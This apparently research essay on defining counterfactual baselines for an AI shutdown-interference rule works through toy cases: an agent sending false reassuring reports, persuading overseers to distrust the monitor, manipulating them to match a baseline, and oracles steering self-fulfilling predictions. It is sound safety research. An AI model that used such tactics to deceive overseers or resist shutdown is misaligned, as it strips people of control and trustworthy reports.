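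Leaving out such variables does little harm to Armstrong and Levinstein's proposal, because they expect a dangerous AI to disturb some of the many facts that remain. But a rule against interfering with shutdown concerns only the shutdown decision, so it can't leave that variable out.

### A signal on a wire

Armstrong and Levinstein also define variables in a way that might seem to provide a shutdown decision even in worlds where the agent never existed. Instead of precisely defining the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange, they can use whatever signal comes out of a particular wire. In worlds with no stock exchange, the wire might carry noise or nothing. That does no harm in their method, which uses the variables only to sort worlds into groups.

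We could treat shutdown the same way and define S as whether a pulse travels along the cable from the overseers' console to the server room. The cable can exist in both worlds, so S always has a value. Suppose that in the world without the agent, technicians test the cable with a pulse in 2% of weeks, so the baseline is 0.02. The honest agent's probability of 0.22 is 0.20 above the baseline, and the falsely reassuring agent's 0.135 is 0.115 above it.

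The arithmetic is correct, but the 0.02 comes from cable maintenance. It measures how often the cable would have carried a pulse, not what the overseers would have decided about the agent. An agent could match the baseline by deceiving its overseers until they pressed the button in only 2% of weeks. It could also persuade them to give their shutdown orders by telephone and then ignore the calls.

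The physical reading keeps more of the original meaning if the switch has a use in both worlds. Suppose it cuts the power to a server room that also houses other programs. The overseers then face a real decision with or without the agent, and comparing the two worlds could show whether the agent made them more reluctant to cut the power. In the world without the agent, however, they would be deciding whether to stop the other programs, so the baseline might be high or low for reasons that have nothing to do with the agent.

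### Counting "no decision" as an answer

A designer could declare what the missing decision counts as instead of looking for a substitute variable. Ordinary language offers some support for counting it as "not shut down". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses the sentence "The tarts were not stolen by the knave: there is no knave", which is true on a reading of "not" that makes a negated sentence true whenever the original lacks a truth value. On this reading, "The overseers did not shut the agent down" is true in a world without the agent, so the baseline b is 0.

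One can also argue that the missing decision counts as a shutdown, because an agent that never existed and an agent that the overseers have stopped both do nothing. If that similarity is what matters, b is 1.

Here is how five versions of the pipeline agent compare under each convention. The gap is the distance between the agent's probability of shutdown and b.

| Agent | Probability of shutdown | Gap if "no decision" counts as no shutdown (b = 0) | Gap if "no decision" counts as shutdown (b = 1) |
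|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks every shutdown | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Always reports "all is well" | 0.135 | 0.135 | 0.865 |
| Reports honestly | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.78 |
| Confesses to a fault every week | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Shuts itself down | 1 | 1 | 0 |

With b = 0, the agent that blocks every shutdown gets a perfect score, and the falsely reassuring agent scores better than the honest one. The two-sided rule would permit only the agent that blocks every shutdown, and the one-sided rule would permit every agent in the table.

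With b = 1, the honest agent does better than the falsely reassuring one, as it should. But an agent that confesses to a fault every week, true or not, does better than both, and an agent that shuts itself down scores perfectly. Both the one-sided and the two-sided rule would permit only an agent whose shutdown is certain. Goldstein and Pamela Robinson, who defend shutdown-seeking agents, would make such agents useful by putting up barriers to shutdown and removing the barriers once the agents have done their tasks.

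The second convention has to apply only where there is no agent. If it counted every missing decision as a shutdown, an agent could keep the overseers' meeting from taking place and score 0 while it went on running.

The table also shows that, under either convention, the gap depends only on the agent's own probability of shutdown. It equals that probability when b is 0, and 1 minus that probability when b is 1. A designer might hope to do better with a number in between, such as the rate at which overseers shut down agents in general. The falsely reassuring agent would then be closer to the baseline if b were below 0.1775, the midpoint between 0.135 and 0.22, and the honest agent would be closer if b were above it. The general rate might be a sensible benchmark, but it comes from worlds with other agents in them.

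### Outcomes that exist in only one arm

Medical statisticians have a well-developed treatment of outcomes that don't always exist, which they use in trials where some patients die before researchers can measure the outcome. Rubin (2006) describes in *Causal Inference Through Potential Outcomes and Principal Stratification* how he encountered this problem while consulting on a drug trial for amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a fatal disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. The main outcome was quality of life two years after patients entered the trial, measured by how much air they could blow out, but many patients didn't live that long.

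A dead patient's quality of life is undefined, but the statisticians on the project were trying to handle it as missing data. *Causal Inference with Truncation-by-Death and Unmeasured Confounding* (2021) distinguishes such outcomes from censored ones, which exist but weren't recorded. Rubin gives parallels from other fields, such as the effect of a teaching programme on the final test scores of students who leave school early, or of job training on the wages of people who have no job.

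To show what goes wrong, Rubin invents a population with four types of patient, called principal strata. A patient's type depends on whether they would live with the treatment and whether they would live without it.

| Type of patient | Share | Average quality of life if treated | Average quality of life if untreated | Effect of treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lives either way | 20% | 900 | 700 | +200 |
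| Lives only if treated | 40% | 600 | undefined | undefined |
| Lives only if untreated | 20% | undefined | 800 | undefined |
| Dies either way | 20% | undefined | undefined | undefined |

Comparing the average quality of life of treated and untreated survivors is misleading because the two groups contain different kinds of people. Among treated survivors, one-third would have lived either way and two-thirds were saved by the drug, and their average is 700. Among untreated survivors, half would have lived either way and half would have died if treated, and their average is 750. The drug therefore seems to reduce quality of life by 50 points, although it adds 200 for the patients who would live either way.

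Another approach gives the dead a quality of life of 0, much as the conventions above gave the missing decision a value. *Matching methods for truncation by death problems* (2021) notes that the resulting effect is well defined but mixes the treatment's effect on survival with its effect on the outcome. Rubin shows how misleading this can be. If the four types were equally common, the average effect would be (200 + 600 − 800 + 0)/4 = 0, and the drug would appear useless. He objects that such a conclusion "conflates facts with value judgments" because it assumes we know how to weigh a given quality of life against death. For an AI agent, counting "no decision" as 0 or 1 mixes the effect of the agent's existence with the agent's effect on its overseers' judgment, and only the second is interference.

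Principal stratification avoids the mixture by looking only at patients who would live either way. Gonçalves, Yamamoto and Suzuki (2026), in *Truncation by death in the sufficient cause framework*, write the resulting quantity, the survivor average causal effect, as

SACE = E[Y¹ − Y⁰ | S¹ = 1, S⁰ = 1]

Here Y¹ and Y⁰ are a patient's outcomes with and without treatment, S¹ and S⁰ record whether the patient survives in each case (S here means survival, not the shutdown decision), and E is the average. In Rubin's example the SACE is 200.

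To apply the method to shutdown, we take the agent's existence as the treatment, the existence of a shutdown decision as survival, and the decision itself as the outcome. There is no case in which a decision about the agent exists both when the agent exists and when it never did. Every decision about the agent corresponds to a patient who lives only if treated, so the SACE is an average over an empty group.

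Principal stratification works in medicine because patients can be alive with or without the treatment. A closer medical parallel would be to ask how being born affects a person's quality of life. Nobody in the untreated group would be alive to have a quality of life, just as Jones has no date of death if he was never born. The method therefore confirms the incoherence argument for full absence rather than getting around it.

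It could still be useful for comparing two agents that both exist, once the comparison lasts longer than a week. An agent that the overseers shut down one week is not there to judge the next. Suppose the comparison between the honest and the falsely reassuring agent lasts four weeks, the weekly probabilities stay the same, and nobody restarts an agent. The honest agent is still running after four weeks with probability 0.78⁴, or about 0.37, and the falsely reassuring agent with probability 0.865⁴, or about 0.56.

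If some pipelines are more prone to faults than others, the honest agents still running will mostly be in the sound ones, while more of the falsely reassuring agents still running will have hidden a fault. Comparing the overseers' fifth-week decisions about the two groups would repeat the mistake of comparing Rubin's survivors. The comparison should include only pipelines where both the honest agent and the falsely reassuring one would have lasted until then. *Characterizing Survivor Principal Strata Over Time* (2026) describes how, in long medical studies, the group that would survive either way can change from one follow-up to the next. Similarly, an evaluator who reported the agents' effect for week two and for week five could be describing different sets of pipelines.

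Gonçalves and colleagues mention another suitable quantity, conditional separable effects. Roughly, one divides a treatment into components that affect survival and components that affect the outcome, then varies only the second kind. For an agent, this would mean keeping it in existence and removing only the part of it that influences the overseers, so the comparison would no longer be with a world in which the agent never existed.

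### Comparing rules for deciding

Overseers often choose a rule for shutdown decisions before any particular case comes up. For example, a company might have a policy of stopping any automated process that its monitor flags. That policy can exist whether or not a particular agent does, so we could ask whether the agent changed the policy instead of whether it changed the decision.

Suppose that under the policy the overseers stop a flagged process with probability 0.9, as in the pipeline example. The falsely reassuring agent now also persuades them that the monitor is oversensitive, and from then on they stop a flagged process with probability 0.4. Flags still come in a tenth of all weeks, so the probability of shutdown is

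0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.04 + 0.045 = 0.085

The probability would have been 0.135 under the old policy, so the agent's campaign against the monitor lowered it by 0.05. This comparison is well defined because both policies use the same evidence and the old policy doesn't assume that the agent exists.

However, comparing policies covers only part of what an agent can do. Before the campaign, the falsely reassuring agent left the policy unchanged, but the overseers applied it to the agent's false reports. A comparison of policies would give that agent a gap of 0, the same as the honest agent, although its reports lower the probability of shutdown from 0.22 to 0.135. To detect the false reports, we would also need to know what evidence about the agent the overseers would have had in the baseline, and in a world without the agent there is none.

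The comparison also works only if the policy would exist without the agent. If the overseers wrote a rule specifically for the pipeline agent, such as "stop it if it writes to the payroll database", nobody would have written that rule otherwise, so the baseline would lack the rule as well as the decision.

One reply is that overseers have dispositions even where they have no written rule. Philosophers have often analysed dispositions using counterfactuals. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is natural to think that a wine glass is disposed to break when dropped provided it would break if somebody dropped it, and this can be true of a glass nobody ever drops. Similarly, in a world without the agent, it could be true that the overseers would stop such an agent if they had one and the monitor flagged it.

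This gives the baseline a probability of shutdown, but only by imagining an agent in the world from which we had removed it. We then have to decide how the imagined agent behaves, which is the choice that removing the agent entirely was supposed to avoid. The overseers' disposition gives one probability of shutdown if the agent reports honestly and another if it always sends reassurance.

A rule that is older than the agent does not necessarily belong in the baseline. A committee might write a general shutdown policy in spring because it knows that the agent will arrive in autumn. The policy mentions no particular system, but the committee might never have met without the plan to build the agent. The policy belongs in the baseline if we remove only the agent, but it may not if we also remove the plan.

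## Which world without the agent is meant?

The committee's policy might still exist if the agent were removed, but not if the plan to build it were removed. "Compare with the agent's absence" therefore doesn't specify a single baseline. This ambiguity would remain even if someone found a way to supply the missing shutdown decision.

### Six absent worlds

At least six situations could count as a world without the agent. They differ mainly in how early they depart from actual history, and so in how much of the arrangement around the agent they keep.

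| World | Are there overseers? | Is there a shutdown procedure? | What could they decide? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody conceived of the agent | The people exist, but probably not in that role | Only if one exists for other systems | Nothing about the agent |
| Developers planned the agent but never built it | Perhaps, if the company appointed them early | Perhaps a draft | Whether to revive the project |
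| Developers built it but never switched it on | Yes | Yes, unused | Whether to start it |
| Somebody switched it on and then off at once | Yes | Yes, just used | Whether to restart it |
| Another system does its job | Probably, for the other system | Probably, for the other system | Whether to shut down the other system |
| There is no advanced AI at all | No | Only for ordinary programs and machines | Whether to stop one of those |

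The rows can overlap, since a company that cancels one agent often buys another.

Only the world where somebody switches the agent off at once contains a decision to shut it down. That decision is part of how the world is defined, so its probability is 1 whatever the overseers are like. The baseline b is therefore 1, which gives the same results as counting "no decision" as a shutdown. Carey and Everitt also compare an agent with a stopped version of itself, but they ask how well off people would be, which doesn't depend on why the agent stopped.

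The reason for the agent's absence matters too. If the company cancelled the pipeline agent because a similar one had ruined a competitor's accounts, its overseers would be warier of every automated system. If the company ran out of money, the overseers might have no jobs. The blocked signal that Armstrong and Levinstein use avoids both problems, because a fluctuation in a gas is no evidence about the agent and leaves the staff and procedures as they were. The drawback is that this world departs from actual history very late, when the agent already exists.

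The same shift occurs in *The mathematics of reduced impact*, an earlier post in this line of work. Informally, the goal is for the actual world not to be very different from one where "the AI didn't exist." In the formal version, a master AI takes a single action, writing the source code of a disciple AI that then goes out into the world. The counterfactual comes from a chance event with a small probability of undoing the effect of that action. If it does, there is presumably no disciple at large, but the master still existed and its overseers would still have to deal with it.

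### What Turner's off state leaves out

Turner's definition of non-obstruction depends heavily on which world without the AI is meant, because it requires that people can achieve each goal at least as well with the AI on as with it off. He excludes silly goals such as "no AI is ever activated", which any AI obstructs because the only way to achieve it is to leave the AI off.

That exclusion does little harm to a rule about shutdown. Overseers rarely want no AI ever to run, but they may well want this agent not to be running after Friday. They can achieve that whether the agent is off or on, provided it stops when told. An agent that resists obstructs their goal, so the rule correctly counts its resistance as obstruction.

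Turner also concedes that the definition can misclassify an AI. Suppose an unfriendly AI will soon arrive and destroy everything if people leave the AI being judged switched off. The value of leaving it off is then 0 for every goal, so even an AI that kills everyone itself counts as non-obstructive, because it also yields 0. Conversely, a friendly AI counts as obstructive if switching it on happens to set off a nuclear bomb through a chain of accidents. Turner accepts these verdicts because his definition concerns what actually happens, regardless of what the AI intended. He would also measure value over a limited period, such as a year, before some other powerful system transforms the world. A one-year limit would exclude a disaster ten years away, but not one that arrives next month.

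### People who keep rebooting

Armstrong and Levinstein had noticed that people may respond to a failed start by trying again, and one commenter on Turner's proposal raised the same problem. If the second AI failed too, there would be another after it, which the commenter compared to an infinite hall of mirrors.

We can put a number on the effect. Let r be the probability that people restart the AI, assume the restarted AI does exactly what the first would have done, and let V(own) be what people would achieve without it. Then

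V(off) = r × V(on) + (1 − r) × V(own)

and so

V(on) − V(off) = (1 − r) × (V(on) − V(own))

Suppose people could achieve 100 on their own but only 50 with the AI on, and r is 0.98. V(off) is then 0.98 × 50 + 0.02 × 100 = 51, so a loss of 50 is measured as a loss of 1.

Turner replied that the off state should reasonably be read as what the designers could do if they pursued their goals by their own power for a limited time, such as a month. In terms of the formula, he sets r to 0.

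This is a fair answer for Turner's purposes, because people can pursue a goal with or without an AI, but it doesn't work for the shutdown decision. If nobody restarts the pipeline agent, the overseers have nothing to shut down. If they do restart it, the agent influences the shutdown decision in the baseline too. Suppose the agent that always reports "all is well" fails to start on Monday and the overseers start it on Tuesday. At the end of the week it sends the same false report, and they shut it down with probability 0.135, as in the actual world. The gap is 0, as it would be for any agent compared with itself.

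### This AI or any AI

In a longer critique of non-obstruction, the critic worries that people who leave one AI off will still become very powerful by other means, and may then pursue the wrong goal. The critic imagines them hastily remaking the world as a utopia for fans of 1980s hairstyles. That goal is extremely achievable without the AI, so a non-obstructive AI has to keep it at least as achievable. It may even have to lock the mistake in early, before people come to regret it. Turner thought it odd that people with different aims would all reach the same strange outcome. The critic answered that the objection holds even if the mistake diverts people from only a few of their goals.

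Another commenter noticed that Turner and the critic had different worlds in mind. Turner seemed to be comparing with a world without AI, and the critic with a world that lacks this AI but may contain others. The critic thought the second kind of world was hard to predict but conceptually simple. A world without any powerful optimiser (a system able to push the world strongly towards some goal) is harder to specify, because it isn't clear what to exclude. Repeatedly improving biological humans and connecting them better might also produce such an optimiser.

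The broader exclusion also causes problems once other AIs exist. Suppose developers build an AI, X, and judge it against a world with no powerful optimisers. X may let somebody build Y, an AI that serves a narrow set of goals, because even Y is an improvement on that world. Y then takes steps that humans can't reverse. If X must now avoid obstructing people, measured from their present position, it has to protect what Y locked in or shut itself down, even if it could have countered Y.

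Turner agreed that leaving one AI off might lead people to switch on a second one that destroys the world, but he thought this a silly baseline for analysing concepts. He preferred to compare with a world like that of the early twenty-first century. To explain why, he described people deploying one system after another to maximise advertisement clicks, each slightly reducing their control over their lives. A weak but well-meaning AI deployed last counts as non-obstructive even though it barely helps, because it is compared with a world that is already bad.

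The critic had already told the other commenter that anyone who wants an AI to beat a moderate standard should say so, instead of using a convoluted counterfactual. That seems right, since the early twenty-first century is a good benchmark for reasons that have little to do with the agent's absence. It has a further drawback as a baseline for the shutdown decision, because the overseers did not yet have that role and so could not have made the decision.

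### Margins and better-informed overseers

The critic also objected that strict non-obstruction can stop an AI from telling people useful things. Suppose two goals, P and Q, look the same to us, and our current plan serves Q very well but P poorly. The AI knows a plan that is much better for P and 99% as good for Q. If it tells us about this plan, we will probably adopt it, which lowers the value for Q by 1%, so the strict rule forbids the AI from telling us.

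Turner suggested allowing a small margin, and the critic agreed that this would deal with the likely cases. If the AI need only preserve 98% of the value that people could achieve with it off, it is allowed to mention the better plan. But when people keep rebooting the AI, the margin can also permit interference that should be ruled out. In the example above, 98% of V(off) is 49.98, so an AI that halves what people could achieve on their own still passes, because the value left is 50.

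A margin on the probability of shutdown has a related weakness, because the cases that matter may be rare. Suppose the pipeline is faulty in only 2% of weeks, and the rule tolerates a gap of 0.02. The honest agent's probability of shutdown is

0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 0.067

The monitor flags half the faults, so the probability for the falsely reassuring agent is

0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.05 = 0.0585

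The gap is 0.0085, so the lying agent passes easily. But whenever there is an unflagged fault, the agent's report lowers the probability of shutdown from 0.9 to 0.05. To catch this, a margin would have to apply separately to the weeks with an unflagged fault.

The critic first suggested comparing with a world where the AI is off but people know everything it knows. This removes an incentive to hide information, since people in the baseline already have it. The pipeline result is also good, because overseers who knew about every fault would shut the agent down with probability 0.22, the same as for the honest agent.

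However, the critic later doubted the idea. If the baseline assumes people who are better informed than they really are, an AI can satisfy the rule by arranging good outcomes for people who act as well as the baseline assumes and terrible ones for everyone else. The shutdown case raises another difficulty, because the agent learned about the fault by running the pipeline. If it had never started, it would have had no fault to report, so a baseline in which the overseers have its knowledge is a world where somebody did its work.

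### When another system would have done the job

Replacement is probably the most realistic of the six worlds. A company that needs its data cleaned would have bought or built something else, and its overseers would have had to decide whether to stop that system. That decision has a probability, so the subtraction can be done. But the result is the difference between two systems, which may have little to do with interference.

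Suppose our pipeline agent is faulty in 20% of weeks, as before, and the same overseers and monitor would have watched any replacement. An honest system that is faulty with probability f is shut down with probability 0.05 + 0.85f. The table gives our agent's probability of shutdown minus that of each of four possible replacements.

| Replacement | Its probability of shutdown | Gap if our agent is honest (0.22) | Gap if our agent always reports "all is well" (0.135) |
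|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, faulty in 20% of weeks | 0.22 | 0 | −0.085 |
| Honest, faulty in 40% of weeks | 0.39 | −0.17 | −0.255 |
| Honest, faulty in 10% of weeks | 0.135 | +0.085 | 0 |
| Always reports "all is well", faulty in 20% of weeks | 0.135 | +0.085 | 0 |

Our honest agent seems to prevent shutdown when compared with a very faulty replacement, although it only breaks down less often. The falsely reassuring agent has a gap of exactly 0 when compared with an honest replacement that is faulty half as often, because its extra faults should raise the probability of shutdown by 0.085 and its false reports lower it by the same amount. It also has a gap of 0 when compared with another system that lies as much as it does, as in the case of Hans and Franz, where a colleague was ready to do the same harm.

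The first row gives the right answer because the replacement differs from our agent only in its reports, which are honest. So the comparison is useful when the replacement does the same work with the same faults and somebody has independently checked that it reports truthfully. It is also useful to a buyer who wants to know which of two products the overseers will stop more often, since the difference in faults should count towards that answer. The comparison misleads when someone treats the result as the agent's influence on the decision without checking why the two systems differ.

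Small differences can also add up when each system replaces the last. Suppose evaluators compare every new version of the pipeline agent with its predecessor and tolerate a drop of 0.02 in the probability of shutdown. If the faults stay the same and the first version was honest, five updates that each pass could lower the probability from 0.22 to 0.12, which is below that of the agent that always reports "all is well". Turner's sequence of advertising systems has the same structure. His remedy of comparing with a fixed earlier state works here if the evaluators keep the first version as their standard.

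If the baseline world contains a shutdown decision, the agent has something to imitate. *Low impact*, an article on the difficulty of defining that idea, uses as its baseline a world where developers tell an AI its task and the AI then does nothing. It warns that the AI might edit its programmers so that they do whatever they would have done in that world. An agent could likewise manipulate its overseers to match their decision about a replacement. If it could predict that they would have kept the replacement running, it could make sure that they kept the agent running too, and the measured gap would be 0 even though the overseers no longer had any say.

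## How can only the agent's outputs to its overseers be removed?

If the baseline puts a replacement in the agent's place, the overseers' shutdown decision is about the replacement. To get a decision about the agent itself, the baseline has to keep the agent in place and remove only its means of influencing the overseers, the most direct of which is what it tells them. Output removal is the baseline in which the agent does the work it actually did and the overseers know it is running, but nothing it writes or sends reaches them before they decide.

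### Defining output removal

The overseers' decision S depends on three things that trace back to the agent: its work W, its outputs to the overseers O, and the overseers' belief B that the agent exists and is running. W covers everything the agent does to the pipeline, including any fault, so it determines what the monitor can flag. O includes the weekly report.

Write S(w, o, b) for the decision they would make given work w, outputs o and belief b. The actual decision is S(W, O, B). Output removal puts an empty output, ∅, in the second place and leaves the other two as they were. The agent's influence through its outputs is then

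I = P(S(W, O, B) = shut down) − P(S(W, ∅, B) = shut down)

A negative I means that the outputs made shutdown less likely.

This differs slightly from the ordinary intervention do(O = ∅), which empties O for everything that depends on it. Overseers may believe that the agent is running partly because it keeps sending reports, so B depends on O. Under do(O = ∅) that belief might weaken, and the overseers might conclude that the agent had crashed and left them nothing to shut down. Output removal needs O to be empty where it feeds into the decision and unchanged where it feeds into the belief. With that dependence written out, the baseline decision is

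S(W, ∅, B(O))

where B(O) is the belief that the overseers formed from the outputs they actually received. This is a nested counterfactual, since the same variable takes one value in the outer expression and another in the inner one.

*Causal Inference with a Graphical Hierarchy of Interventions* (Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2014) provides the formal basis by distinguishing node interventions from edge interventions. A node intervention sets a variable for every arrow leaving it in the causal graph, while an edge intervention sets it separately for each arrow. Output removal is an edge intervention on the arrow from O to S.

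In the pipeline, suppose the overseers have agreed beforehand to decide without the report, so they read nothing into its absence. They then shut the agent down with probability 0.9 if there is a flag and 0.1 if there isn't. The monitor flags a tenth of all weeks, so the baseline is

0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18

| Agent | Probability of shutdown with its outputs | With its outputs removed | I |
|---|---|---|---|
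| Always reports "all is well" | 0.135 | 0.18 | −0.045 |
| Reports honestly | 0.22 | 0.18 | +0.04 |
| Confesses to a fault every week | 0.9 | 0.18 | +0.72 |

Under the one-sided rule, the falsely reassuring agent now fails and the honest one passes. No convention for filling in the missing decision produced this result without also requiring that shutdown be certain.

The agreement beforehand matters because if the report simply failed to arrive, the overseers would shut down an unflagged agent with probability 0.3. The baseline would then be 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.36, and the honest agent would seem to be preventing its own shutdown.

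Unlike full absence, this baseline includes a decision to compare with, because the agent exists in it and was running. W and B also keep their actual values, so nobody has to work out who would have cleaned the data or whether the company would have hired any overseers.

### Path-specific effects

An edge intervention isolates a path-specific effect, the part of a cause's influence that travels along chosen arrows. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) restates Judea Pearl's definition of this effect. Under this definition, we compare an action with a default action, but let the difference between them spread only along the chosen arrows. Everything else takes the value it would have had under the default.

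Farquhar and colleagues train agents by marking part of the environment, such as a person's political beliefs, as "delicate", meaning that it is hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate. The agent then gets credit only for effects that don't pass through the delicate part.

Farquhar and colleagues give a small example in which an agent is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the path, and the agent can barge them into the river. An ordinary agent does this and earns 10. Farquhar and colleagues' agent scores every plan as if the person were still on the path, do(position = path), so barging gains nothing and it takes the long way. But if the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short way, because it still responds to the real situation.

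An agent trained like this has no incentive to push people into rivers, but it can still do so as a side effect. Farquhar and colleagues show this in a simulated content recommender, where they treat users' preferences as delicate. Their training reduced the drift in preferences but didn't eliminate it. Even random recommendations caused some drift, because the simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw. This is a reason for a rule against interference to measure I as well as remove the incentive. An agent might reassure its overseers out of a habit it picked up in training, without aiming to influence their decision.

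They prefer to use the behaviour of a trusted policy as the default. They suggest using a rule for how the delicate state usually develops, or freezing that state at its present value, when designers can't simulate such a policy. In the pipeline, a trusted policy would presumably send an honest report, while output removal uses a fixed empty value. A practical advantage of the empty value is that nobody needs to know what an honest report would have contained.

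Farquhar and colleagues warn that experiments can't identify these path-specific effects without further assumptions, except over a single time step. That exception roughly fits one weekly decision, but not a series of decisions that each affect what the agent does next.

### Splitting a treatment in two

Medical statisticians can make such comparisons testable by dividing the treatment itself. Robins, Richardson and Shpitser (2020), in *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis*, explain this with a trial that helps people stop smoking. Stopping reduces heart attacks, partly by reducing high blood pressure, and the researchers want to know how much of the benefit comes by other routes. To find out, they need the heart attack rate among people who smoke but have the blood pressure they would have had as non-smokers. No experiment on smoking and blood pressure can produce such people,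 because nobody can both smoke and not smoke.

Pearl motivated the question with a story about nicotine-free cigarettes. Robins and colleagues noticed that the story doesn't involve intervening on blood pressure. It splits the cigarette into nicotine and everything else, and removes the nicotine. The existing trial is enough to predict what nicotine-free cigarettes would do if nicotine affects the heart only through blood pressure, the other ingredients don't affect blood pressure, and nothing unmeasured affects both blood pressure and heart attacks.

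With invented numbers, say that half of smokers have high blood pressure and a fifth of those who quit do. Among smokers, the risk of a heart attack is 0.10 with high blood pressure and 0.04 without. Ordinary cigarettes give a risk of

0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.07

For nicotine-free cigarettes, we keep the smokers' risks but use the quitters' blood pressure:

0.2 × 0.10 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.052

Nobody in the trial smoked a nicotine-free cigarette, but if somebody starts selling them, researchers can check the 0.052 in a new trial. *Causal mediation analysis for a time-to-event endpoint* (2026) treats chemotherapy the same way, as two components, one that causes toxicity and one that kills cancer cells. According to the paper, existing data can't verify the central assumption, but giving the components separately could in principle test it.

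The effects of such components are known as separable effects. An AI agent can be split like the cigarette, into its work and its reports. The two always occur together in its past record, but a muted agent, which works and doesn't report, is much easier to arrange than a new kind of cigarette, because someone only has to withhold the reports.

This also repairs the comparison with medical trials, in which the existence of a shutdown decision corresponds to a patient's survival. *Translating questions to estimands in randomized clinical trials with intercurrent events* (2021) defines the conditional separable effect only for those who survive under a fixed setting of the component that affects survival. Here that setting gives everyone a working agent, so every ordinary review qualifies, whereas the group of decisions that would exist with or without the agent was empty.

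The definition requires that the other component, here the reports, have no effect on survival. This condition would fail if an agent's reports were so soothing that the overseers cancelled their review, because the reports would then determine whether a decision was made. An evaluator can deal with this by fixing the date of each review in advance and recording a cancelled review as a decision to let the agent run.

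Some treatments are hard to split. *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis* (2020) gives the example of knee surgery, whose components include the quality of the artificial knee and of the surgeon. Dividing the surgery does little to help researchers isolate the benefit that comes through faster walking, since both components probably affect walking speed. Agents whose work consists of writing for their overseers pose the same difficulty.

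### Answers that nobody reads

AI safety researchers arrived at output removal while trying to make oracles safe. An oracle, in their sense, is an AI system that can do nothing except answer questions. It could still cause harm through its answers, by persuading people to release it or by making its own predictions come true. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, assume the worst, namely that at least one possible answer would lead to the oracle's release and that the oracle would give that answer if it paid. Their counterfactual oracle works as follows:

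1. People ask about some measurable quantity F, such as a company's share price in three months, and the oracle produces an answer o.
2. A chance event E, the erasure event, happens with a small probability.
3. If E doesn't happen, the oracle gets a reward of 0 and is switched off at once. Only then do people read the answer.
4. If E happens, nobody ever reads the answer. An automated system waits until F is known, compares it with o, and rewards the oracle for accuracy.

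The oracle's reward is therefore R′ = I_E × R, where R is the score for accuracy and I_E is 1 if the erasure event happens and 0 otherwise. The oracle can get a reward only when no one can read its answer, so it gains nothing by writing an answer that manipulates readers.

With a suitable score, such as minus the squared error, −(F − o)², the oracle does best by answering E(F | E), where the first E means expected value and the second is the event that nobody reads the answer. Suppose we asked the pipeline agent, under these rules, for the probability that its overseers would shut it down this week, and the erasure also covered everything else it sent them. The answer with the highest expected score would be 0.18, the output-removal baseline.

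Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network on this scheme to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. With no published prediction, the profits ranged from 25 down to 0. Published predictions were partly self-fulfilling, because a company then earned 70% of what it would have made without one, plus 60% of the prediction. If a company would have made 6 and the network's published prediction was 6, it earned 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. The network learned only from the cases where its prediction was erased, and its error fell to zero in those cases but not in the published ones.

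The published predictions were off because the network had learned to predict what would happen without them. An oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its published predictions could have made its prediction for that company exactly right by publishing 10.5, since 4.2 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. The network's error comes from not steering the outcome in this way, and it also measures the prediction's influence, which is 7.8 − 6 = 1.8.

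Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that after an oracle's answer is erased, people must not put the same question to a second oracle. Otherwise the first oracle predicts a world in which people read the second one's answer and are influenced by it. The same applies to shutdown. If overseers respond to a withheld report by asking another copy of the agent how the week went, they haven't removed the agent's outputs.

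### The same device in a model

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) shows which arrows the scheme cuts in each of its two modes, which a biased coin flip chooses between. In "read mode", people read the answer and the reward is always 0, which cuts the arrows into the reward. In "reward mode", nobody reads the answer, which cuts the arrow from the answer to the world.

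A companion paper, *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019), replaces the coin with a twin network, a causal graph containing an actual and a counterfactual copy of the world. The answer affects only the actual copy, and the reward depends only on the counterfactual one.

For the shutdown decision, a twin network would use the same fault, flag and overseers' moods in both copies, but send the agent's report to only one. Suppose we represent the overseers' mood by a random number between 0 and 1, and they shut the agent down if the number is below the probability in the table. In an unflagged week, that probability is 0.05 with a false report and 0.1 without one. The report therefore changes the decision only when the number falls between the two, which happens in 5% of unflagged weeks, or 4.5% of all weeks. This is the same gap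 of 0.045 as before, but the twin network also identifies the weeks responsible for it. To identify them, we have to assume that one number governs both copies, which nobody could check.

In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, Holtman (2021) describes an oracle that erases answers only in its model. The oracle learns how the real world works, then builds a planning world in which people always see a blank screen. It chooses the answer that would be most accurate in the planning world and displays it in the real one, so no real answer has to be erased.

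The oracle has to predict how people react to a blank screen, but its records contain no blank screens. Holtman interprets Armstrong and O'Rourke's real erasures as a kind of exploration that supplies the missing data. He also suggests using occasions when people received an answer to a different question, which told them as little about the present one as a blank screen would. For the pipeline agent, those would be reviews held after it had reported only on an unrelated matter.

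### Why the overseers have to commit in advance

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) describe a similar problem in *Conditioning Predictive Models*. They consider models that predict the world from observations, as they think language models may do. To stop such a model from making self-fulfilling predictions, one could ask it to predict a world in which nobody reads its output. But people seldom ignore a powerful predictor for no reason, so the model may conclude that something strange is going on, perhaps that a deceptive AI has already taken over.

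Suppose, for illustration, that the model assigns a probability of 1 in 10,000 to a deceptive AI being in control. Suppose also that people would ignore the predictor with probability 1 in 100 if a deceptive AI is in control, and 1 in 100,000 if not. Conditioning on people ignoring the predictor then raises the probability that a deceptive AI is in control from 0.01% to about 9%.

In Hubinger and colleagues' better version, people commit beforehand to ignore the output whenever a true random number generator produces a certain number. We can then ask for a prediction given that number. If the number comes up 5% of the time whoever is in control, it is no evidence of who that is, and the probability stays at 0.01%.

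For the same reason, the pipeline's baseline is 0.18 when the overseers know that a random draw withheld the report and 0.36 when the report unexpectedly fails to arrive.

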